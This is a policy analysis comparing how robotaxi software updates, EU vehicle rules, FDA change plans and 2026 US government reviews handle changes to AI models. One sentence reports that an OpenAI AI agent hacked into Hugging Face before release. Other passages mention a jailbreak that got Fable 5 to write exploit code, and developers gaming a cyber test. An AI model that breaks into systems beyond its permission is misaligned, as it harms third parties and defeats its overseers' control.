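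Dated accounts of Waymo's actions are available for three later recalls. The dates for the two 2026 recalls come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones.

| Fault | Vehicles | First event in the report | Temporary limit on driving | Software fix on all cars | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
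| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Sep 22, 2025 | None reported | Nov 17, 2025, after 56 days | Dec 10, 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Apr 20, 2026 | The same day | Still in development when Waymo filed | May 6, 2026 |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Apr 11, 2026 | After a committee meeting on Apr 20 | Jun 29, 2026, after 79 days | Jul 2, 2026 |

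These corrections were fast by the standards of either California agency. Waymo can also keep its cars away from the places where a fault appears, which is quicker than changing their software. When an empty car drove into floodwater in April 2026, Waymo restricted driving that same day in places and weather with a high risk of flooding. It reported no such restriction in the school-bus case, although Austin's school district had asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

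Waymo installed its school-bus fix quickly, but the fix clearly did not end the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The weekly rate of violations could still have fallen a good deal, because the period after installation was much longer. Only 56 days passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, compared with 354 days from then until the inquiry.

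The freeway case is worse for Waymo. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, wrote new software, and began returning to freeways on June 25. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

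This time the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California, citing recurring incursions despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The November 11 order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, so the company cannot continue driverless freeway driving as testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

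About a week later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), nearly four times as many as the May 2025 recall. A mistake in a routine update now reaches far more cars at once, but fleet growth is not among the changes that need the DMV's approval.

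### Europe approves the update process

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their new car models meet federal standards, without needing federal approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if the cars don't comply. European countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a model before the manufacturer may sell it. Over-the-air updates created a problem for type approval, because the car on the road could soon differ from the car the authority had approved.

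UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021 and now compulsory for new cars in the European Union, regulates software updates in two steps. First, the manufacturer must obtain a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to plan, test, document and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, during which the authority can check that the manufacturer still follows these procedures.

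In the second step, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects any system covered by the type approval, and record its reasoning. If an update would affect the car's compliance with the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. Other updates can go straight to customers. An identification number for the approved software lets inspectors check which version a car is running.

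The main weakness is that the manufacturer first judges which updates matter. Waymo's August 2025 release shows how that judgment could go wrong. Its engineers presumably saw the new prediction method as an improvement, and a manufacturer in their position might have recorded in good faith that it did not affect compliance. Under the European rules, however, the manufacturer would have had a written assessment that the authority could demand, whereas the DMV is not notified of releases.

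Regulation 156 covers all kinds of software, including software in ordinary cars with human drivers. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems adds requirements for the driving itself. A manufacturer must present a safety case, undergo an audit of how it manages safety, and monitor and report on its vehicles once they are in use. The approach resembles California's 2026 rules, except that the approval covers the driving system. A manufacturer is therefore much more likely to have to return to the authority for an update that substantially changes how the car drives.

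### Who controls the gate

In California, Waymo needs the DMV's approval before it enters a new city, uses a new type of road or changes its hours. This control matters because each of these steps exposes more people to any faults in the software. Waymo itself approves changes in how the cars drive. Its Field Safety Committee and Safety Board can restrict service, and they have done so several times. But their members answer to a company that loses money when its cars are idle, and the school-bus fault reached the public in a routine release that Waymo had cleared.

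A state review of every update would also be risky, because it could delay safety fixes. Cruise's first driverless deployment application spent 185 days with the DMV. If the fix that Waymo's committee approved on October 30, 2025, had then spent as long there, it would have reached the cars in early May 2026, near the end of the school year. Officials also might not have caught the original fault. To do so, they would have needed to test how every release behaved around stopped school buses, even releases meant to change something else.

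A regulator could avoid the worst of the delay by letting companies install urgent corrections and restrictions at once, while requiring a short review or a slower rollout for routine releases. Companies would then have a reason to label routine releases as urgent. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so the regulator would have to review the urgent ones afterwards.

The freeway ban comes closest to an outside check on a particular piece of software. In June 2026 Waymo itself decided that its fix was good enough to return its cars to freeways. After the November ban, it must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV will lift the ban only when it is satisfied. The state normally leaves this decision to the company, and has taken it back only for this fault and only on freeways.

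It did so after at least 16 cars had driven into closed or construction areas in seven months. The state could learn from the Highway 101 incident without anyone having been hurt in it. The DMV could also limit its action to freeways, because they are easy to define and Waymo can keep its cars off them. A general-purpose AI model has fewer such boundaries, so it is harder to limit a faulty version to safe uses and to decide which changes need a new license.

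## When an updated AI model counts as a new one

California's list of robotaxi changes would not suit language models, so a licensing law would need another way to decide which changes are material. If every change counted as material, a developer might need a new license several times a week, but if only a new product name counted, the developer could avoid applying by keeping the old name. The definition also affects the calculation of review times, because T would become the interval between material changes, which could be much longer than the interval between releases.

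### Four tests for a material change

| Test | A change is material if | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Further training uses more than a set amount of computing | Large-scale retraining | New tools, weaker safeguards, longer reasoning |
| Measured capability | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities rise by a set amount | Gains from any source | Abilities that nobody tests |
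| Changed safeguards | The developer loosens filters, refusals or monitoring | The same model with fewer protections | A more capable model behind the same protections |
| Changed use or access | The model gets new tools or users, or the developer publishes its weights | Wider exposure and new ways to act | Retraining behind an unchanged product |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of these to measure. The developer usually knows the figure before training starts, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, even though they rely on it. It is an even worse proxy for the effect of an update. Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can stop a model from refusing dangerous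 requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, while a much larger run on translated novels, for example, might hardly affect the risk.

Measured capability comes closest to what a regulator cares about. But the developer must test every update to find out whether it needs permission, so even exempt updates take some time. The results also depend on the testers' effort, since a model that fails a task with a simple instruction may succeed with better instructions or more attempts.

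Under a test based on safeguards, Claude Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 would count as different models. Presumably a developer should be free to tighten its safeguards without seeking approval, but it is not always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens them. A filter adjusted to stop blocking students' biology questions may also let through more questions from people trying to make a weapon.

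The test in California's robotaxi rules is mostly whether use or access has changed. A similar test for AI would have covered Google's decision to let Gemini 3.5 Flash operate a computer. It probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's replacements of the model behind the name "chat-latest", if customers could use the new model only in the same ways as the old one.

A law could count a change as material if the change meets any one of the four tests. This closes most of the gaps but also produces the most license applications.

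### Definitions in American law and bills

The definitions now in force mostly determine when a developer must publish a report, so they have not been tested in a licensing system. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer's modifications to its own model clearly count, but Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the law does not make clear whether an unaffiliated company's modifications do.

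The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, goes further towards a definition. As introduced in July 2026, the bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples in the bill are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. The definition covers changes in how a model is used or who can access it, but only if they matter for severe risks.

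The limit makes the definition somewhat circular, because a developer must report on a change that calls for a risk assessment but may need to do part of that assessment to find out whether one is required. The bill leaves the details to regulations, which a new Commerce Department official would have to issue within 180 days of enactment. Large developers would also have to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer would therefore make the first judgment itself, as a car manufacturer does under the European rules on software updates.

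A more serious problem is that the definition does not clearly cover retraining. If a developer trains a model further and offers it in the same way, it has changed the model but arguably not how the model is deployed. The developer would still have to file a report if the result were a "new" model, but the bill does not define "new". Elsewhere, the bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that training is one kind of substantial modification. The sponsors seem to have intended that reading, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* uses "substantial modification" to describe all training after the first run. Regulations could presumably settle this, but a law that required permission rather than a report should itself make clear whether it covers such a common change.

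The bill refers to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) in its rule for counting compute. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including all later training by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the bill covers the model even though neither stage reached the threshold alone. This is a sensible way to stop developers from avoiding coverage by splitting up their training. But the rule only determines whether the bill covers a model, and does not specify how much more training would make a covered model a new one.

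Under H.R. 9925, a developer must publish its report before or at release, and it does not have to wait for a response. Misjudging whether a modification makes a new model could cost it up to $1 million a day. In a licensing system, the same mistake would put an unlawful product on the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, so this may soon be a practical concern. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has put forward a revised version of that bill.

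### How the European Union treats updates

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that may pose systemic risks. The Act presumes such risks when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, nothing the original developer does to a model after pre-training, the large first training run, creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). An outside company can become the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original, but its duties are limited to the modification.

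An outsider modifying a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have to use more than 10²⁶, a third of the original compute, for the result to count as a new model. That amount is enough to make a model "frontier" under the American bill. If the outsider cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below the line. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the one-third figure as a presumption and says the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. Under that reading, the rules could cover a dangerous modification that used little compute, although the FAQ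 describes the compute line as if it were the whole test.

The EU definition's apparent leniency toward the original developer makes more sense for continuing duties than it would for a license. A developer that must manage a model's risks throughout its life has to do so after each update, whether or not the result is called a new model. A license requires a decision at a particular moment. If a licensing law borrowed the EU definition, one approval could cover years of further training, provided that the developer never started again from scratch. This would be a large exemption, because models now gain much of their skill in programming and mathematics from training after the first run.

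The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with updates more directly. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for example if further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed the model's capabilities. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model. They must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

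The code allows a lighter assessment for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. A model qualifies only if, for each risk, the developer has no reason to expect new ways for it to cause that harm, it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant quick tests, and no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk. This could save a lot of work on smaller and cheaper models. It would help less with new flagships, because developers release them for their greater capabilities.

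### Five changes under these definitions

The table applies the definitions to five changes that the original developer could make to a model. In each case, all of these rules cover the model. A point release is a modest update with a slightly higher version number, and the one in the table comes from further training of the same model. The reasoning budget is the amount of computing a model may use to work on a problem before it answers.

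| Change | Tests that could catch it | H.R. 9925, July 2026 version | EU guidelines | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point release | Compute or capability, if the increase is large enough | Report if the model counts as "new"; otherwise unclear | Same model | Updated report if capabilities change materially |
| Looser safety filter | Safeguards | Report if significant enough to need a risk assessment | Same model | Updated report if the case for accepting the risks weakens |
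| New tool access | Use or access; capability, if testers use the tool | Probably a report, as a new feature | Same model | Updated report if capabilities change materially |
| Longer reasoning budget | Capability | Unclear; may not be a new feature | Same model | Updated report if capabilities change materially |
| Newly trained model, old name | Compute; usually capability | Report on a new model | New model | New report, perhaps with a lighter assessment |

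The longer reasoning budget is the hardest of these to classify, because the developer might change only one setting. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a difficult problem on each attempt and can recognize a correct solution. With ten independent attempts, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. It could still exceed the gain from a point release, and a rule based on training compute would not capture it.

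A newly trained model is easy to classify once a regulator knows about it, but its name may not show that it is new. A licensing law would therefore need to give each approved set of weights an identifier that inspectors could check, much as European regulators do with approved car software.

### Ten updates that each fall below the threshold

A developer could divide a large change into smaller ones that each fall below any numerical threshold, either to avoid review or because it improves its models gradually.

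Suppose the regulator approves a model that scores 40% on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer needs a new license if an update raises the score by 10 percentage points or more. The developer then releases ten updates that each add 3 points.

| Update | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last approved version | New license needed, measured from last approved version |
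|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 46% | 3 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 49% | 3 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 52% | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 55% | 3 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 58% | 3 | 6 | No |
| 7 | 61% | 3 | 9 | No |
| 8 | 64% | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 9 | 67% | 3 | 3 | No |
| 10 | 70% | 3 | 6 | No |

Suppose a law requires a new license when a model's benchmark score rises by at least 10 percentage points, and a developer releases ten updates that each add 3 points, raising the score from 40% to 70%. If the law compares each update with the previous version, the developer never needs a new license. If it compares each update with the last approved version, the developer must apply at the fourth and eighth updates. The law could also add up the compute used since the last approval. If each update uses 5% of the original training compute and the threshold is one-third, the seventh update brings the total to 35% and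 requires a new license.

Measuring from the last approved version also makes real gains easier to distinguish from random error. If testers use a fresh set of 200 questions for each version, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. They could not reliably detect a real gain of 3 points, so even a very strict threshold would fail if applied to one update at a time. Gains that accumulate over several updates are easier to detect, since 12 points is more than twice the standard error and 30 points is about six times it.

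This is much less work for the regulator than reviewing every release. If the developer released an update every 25 days, close to the median gap for all three companies' models, it would need a new license only every 100 days. A 30-day review would finish well before the next application arrived.

The method has practical difficulties. The regulator needs to keep the approved version, or at least detailed results from it, because developers may soon retire it and testers will want to try new tests on both versions. Tests also stop being useful as scores approach 100%, since a model that already scores 95% cannot gain another 10 points. Finally, a developer might make a model slightly better at programming, loosen a filter a little and add a minor tool, and these changes could be dangerous together even if each stayed below its own threshold. Testers should therefore compare complete products,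 with the tools, filters and reasoning budgets that customers would get. Testing only the changed part could miss such a combination, much as it could have missed Waymo's school-bus fault.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. Manufacturers generally need to make a new submission when they significantly modify a marketed device. If the device uses AI, they may want to retrain it often. A predetermined change control plan lets them make these changes without a new submission each time, as the consultancy McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

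Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarizes the plan's three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, an explanation of how it will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the initial application, so later changes that follow it need no new marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

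For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner and install the update at once, as long as the new version still detected at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of 1,000 scans. The FDA would have reviewed the change before the company made it.

A plan for a language model might look like this, with limits chosen only for illustration.

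| Planned change | Test agreed in advance | Back to the regulator if |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on recent documents | All dangerous-capability tests | Any score is 10 points or more above the approved version's |
| Fewer refusals of harmless questions | A secret set of harmful requests, held by the regulator | The product answers more of them than the approved version did |
| A tool from an agreed list | Long tasks with the tool switched on | The model completes any task on a list of dangerous ones |
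| A longer reasoning budget | All dangerous-capability tests at the new maximum | Any score is 10 points or more above the approved version's |

The plan would not cover changes such as publishing the weights or replacing the model with a newly trained one. A developer could make the routine improvements it does cover without waiting, and the regulator would already have agreed to the tests. This is better than leaving developers to decide whether an update is substantial when they have already built it and want to sell it.

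The plan works less well for training. Stroke software has one task, and the FDA knows it can fail by missing a stroke or reporting one that isn't there. A general-purpose model can acquire abilities its developer did not intend, which was one of the main reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for acting before release. Training a model to write better programs may also make it better at attacking other people's programs. A plan with good cybersecurity tests should catch that, but it cannot include a specific test for an ability that no one has thought of. An update that added such an ability would pass every agreed test and reach the public without any official having looked at it.

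A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring outside experts to examine each retrained model for a week or two without a fixed list of tests. If they found a significant ability that the plan didn't describe, the developer would have to submit a new application. But this review would take up some of the time the plan was supposed to save, and the experts may still miss something. The plan could also require the developer to return to the last approved version if an unexpected ability were discovered after release. That is feasible for a model on the developer's own servers, though by then people may have been using the new ability for weeks.

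## What government review before release did in the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government held up Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13 days. Officials had no licensing law to apply, so they used export controls in the first case and a request in the second. These delays are the best evidence so far of how long a government check on a frontier model might take, although only one came before release.

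### The order of June 2

The government became concerned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to vetted organizations for defensive use, through a program called Project Glasswing.

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

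*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the order Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a threshold based on classified tests of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

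The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer that went through both stages could wait well over 30 days before public release.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. But it leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

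### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

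The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could produce the same demonstration.

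If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. But the finding comes from the company whose product the government had stopped, and officials gave no detailed public account to compare it with.

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's outputs. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

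The Fable case was therefore a recall, although in the weeks before the launch Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. This cooperation did not assure the company that it could keep the model on sale. When California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it announced its grounds, which officials did not do in the Fable case.

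### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Shortly before that, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. Axios describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

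OpenAI agreed, and the preview went to about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer systems.

On July 7 a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

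### The delays beside the release intervals

The table compares these delays, and the periods in the order and its earlier draft, with the median time between flagship model releases. That median is 69 days for Anthropic and 75 days for OpenAI.

| Delay or rule | Period | Days | Share of the median flagship gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, selected US organizations | Jun 12 to Jun 26 | 14 | 20% |
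| Fable 5, all users | Jun 12 to Jul 1 | 19 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6, general release | Jun 26 to Jul 9 | 13 | 17% |
| Longest government access under the June order | – | 30 | 40–43% |
| Mandatory testing in the earlier draft | – | 90 | 120–130% |

Neither public delay was close to as long as a full model generation. Each company released a general-purpose model about every 24 days, and the delay was about half that long for GPT-5.6 and about four-fifths for Fable 5. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have been longer than even the gaps between flagship releases, so officials reviewing one model at a time would have fallen behind with a single developer.

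The delays also had little visible effect on the pace of releases. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than the company's median. Anthropic could release Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, because the controls applied only to the two named models.

The government's involvement with GPT-5.6 lasted longer than the delay. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12, according to Axios' source, so at least 27 days passed between the first contact and the public launch. The first two weeks caused no delay because OpenAI was not yet ready to release the model. A 30-day review could likewise cause much less than 30 days of delay if it overlapped with the developer's final work.

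If testing starts early, officials test an unfinished model that the developer may change before release. When the administration presented its framework in August, it encouraged companies to share versions as close to the public release as possible. Testing these versions is more informative, but more of the 30 days would then delay the release.

### What happened during the delays

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. CAISI also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the export controls are harder to explain, since the Amazon researchers had bypassed the old safeguards.

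OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government. Smillie notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026) that he gave no details. Nextgov reported in *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) that it was unclear whether OpenAI had altered the models themselves. Without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 any safer.

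One purpose of early access is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. The best example is Mythos Preview, which vetted partners had for about two months before Fable 5 came out. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Anthropic reported thousands of flaws found with the model, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It is unclear how many of these flaws the partners had fixed by June. Anthropic, however, chose to restrict Mythos Preview before the order existed.

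There is even less evidence for GPT-5.6. Twenty organizations could have done useful work in 13 days, but nobody seems to have published what they repaired. The export controls worked against this purpose because defensive users lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

Negotiation also took up some of the time. Altman negotiated with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for government tests, and to warn the government promptly about serious jailbreaks. These promises may matter more than the new classifier because they apply to future models. It is not public how much of each delay went to testing and how much to negotiation, so neither delay can be treated as pure review time.

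### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The order did not classify the framework, but a White House official said this did not oblige the administration to share it with everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented it to selected companies. The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The companies that attended agreed to this arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported.

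Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, officials from several agencies would review the models, which would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

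Excluding open models leaves a serious gap. Review before release is more valuable for them than for closed models, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The administration may have judged that open models were too far behind to matter, or that it could do little about foreign ones.

Companies were also unsure when a new version needed a new review. One source summed up the government's definition as "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. That definition may be enough for a voluntary arrangement among a few companies that talk to officials every week, but it would not settle whether any of the disputed updates described earlier, such as a longer reasoning budget, needs a new review.

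There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. A published cyber test could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. This is presumably why the order classifies the test and the threshold. But publishing the number of days allowed, the offices involved and the way to contest a decision would not help attackers.

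### GPT-6 Astra and later models

The next known review was of GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own safety rules, and would slow the model's development while it strengthened testing and security. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the announcement, and confirmed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level.

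The 27 days do not measure government review, because OpenAI had imposed the slowdown on itself. Without a planned release date, it is impossible to say how much of the period was delay. The government did review the model, and Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but neither side seems to have disclosed how long it took. In July he had predicted that the next review would be much smoother, and he may well have been right.

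Astra also shows that a review beginning 30 days before launch could come too late to prevent incidents that happen before release. Before the model was released, one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI strengthened its internal controls that summer after the hack. The August framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

Less is known about government review of later models. It is unclear whether officials reviewed Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, or the November flagships Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and if so for how long. The September models seem obvious candidates for review because Anthropic described them as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework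 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House later that month calls for outside auditors, but not for government approval of each model.

### Whether this amounted to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It says the administration's actions together gave the president control over when companies may release powerful models, without any authority from Congress, even though no single step created a licensing system. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. It is especially worried about favoritism, since a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.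 It points out that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes licensing AI but reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise and considers it worse than a formal one. Cato argues that the FDA's process may be slow and burdensome, but it ties decisions to specific risks and offers due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over an objection that the public learned about from the press.

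The administration says it asked companies to cooperate and they did. The June order describes review as a way to deploy secure technology quickly without burdensome regulation, and officials maintain that companies remained free to release their models. The administration also wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

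GPT-5.6 did not strictly need a license, since OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching it on June 26. But OpenAI had seen the government force a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier, so a government request must have put some pressure on it. The term "license" fits Fable 5 and Mythos 5 better. From June 12, Anthropic could not lawfully offer them to foreign nationals, and it needed government approval to bring Mythos 5 back even for American organizations. The denial that any permission was "required or granted" was accurate about the June order but hard to reconcile with the export controls.

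Anthropic had taken part in government testing before it released Fable 5, and there is no public evidence that it had refused a request. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far in describing the administration as punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, as does Cato in concluding that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation. It is more troubling that cooperation did not protect the company. A developer would have less reason to submit its next model if a favorable test counted for nothing afterwards.

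Many critics want Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to work with Congress on a public framework, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process. Some bills now before Congress would set review periods.

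### Whether a formal review could be as fast

On an optimistic reading, these events show that government review can keep pace with AI development. Officials tested a frontier model, the developer made changes, and the public got it 13 days late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together release a model about every eleven days, so 13-day reviews would need only two teams working in parallel. However, the GPT-5.6 talks involved two cabinet secretaries, who could hardly negotiate more than thirty releases a year.

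On the opposite reading, the government was fast only because it skipped the steps that make a regulator accountable. It had no published standard to apply, gave no written reasons and offered no appeal. Such steps can be slow. Public comments, notice and a postponed vote took up more than half of the CPUC's 241-day review of Waymo.

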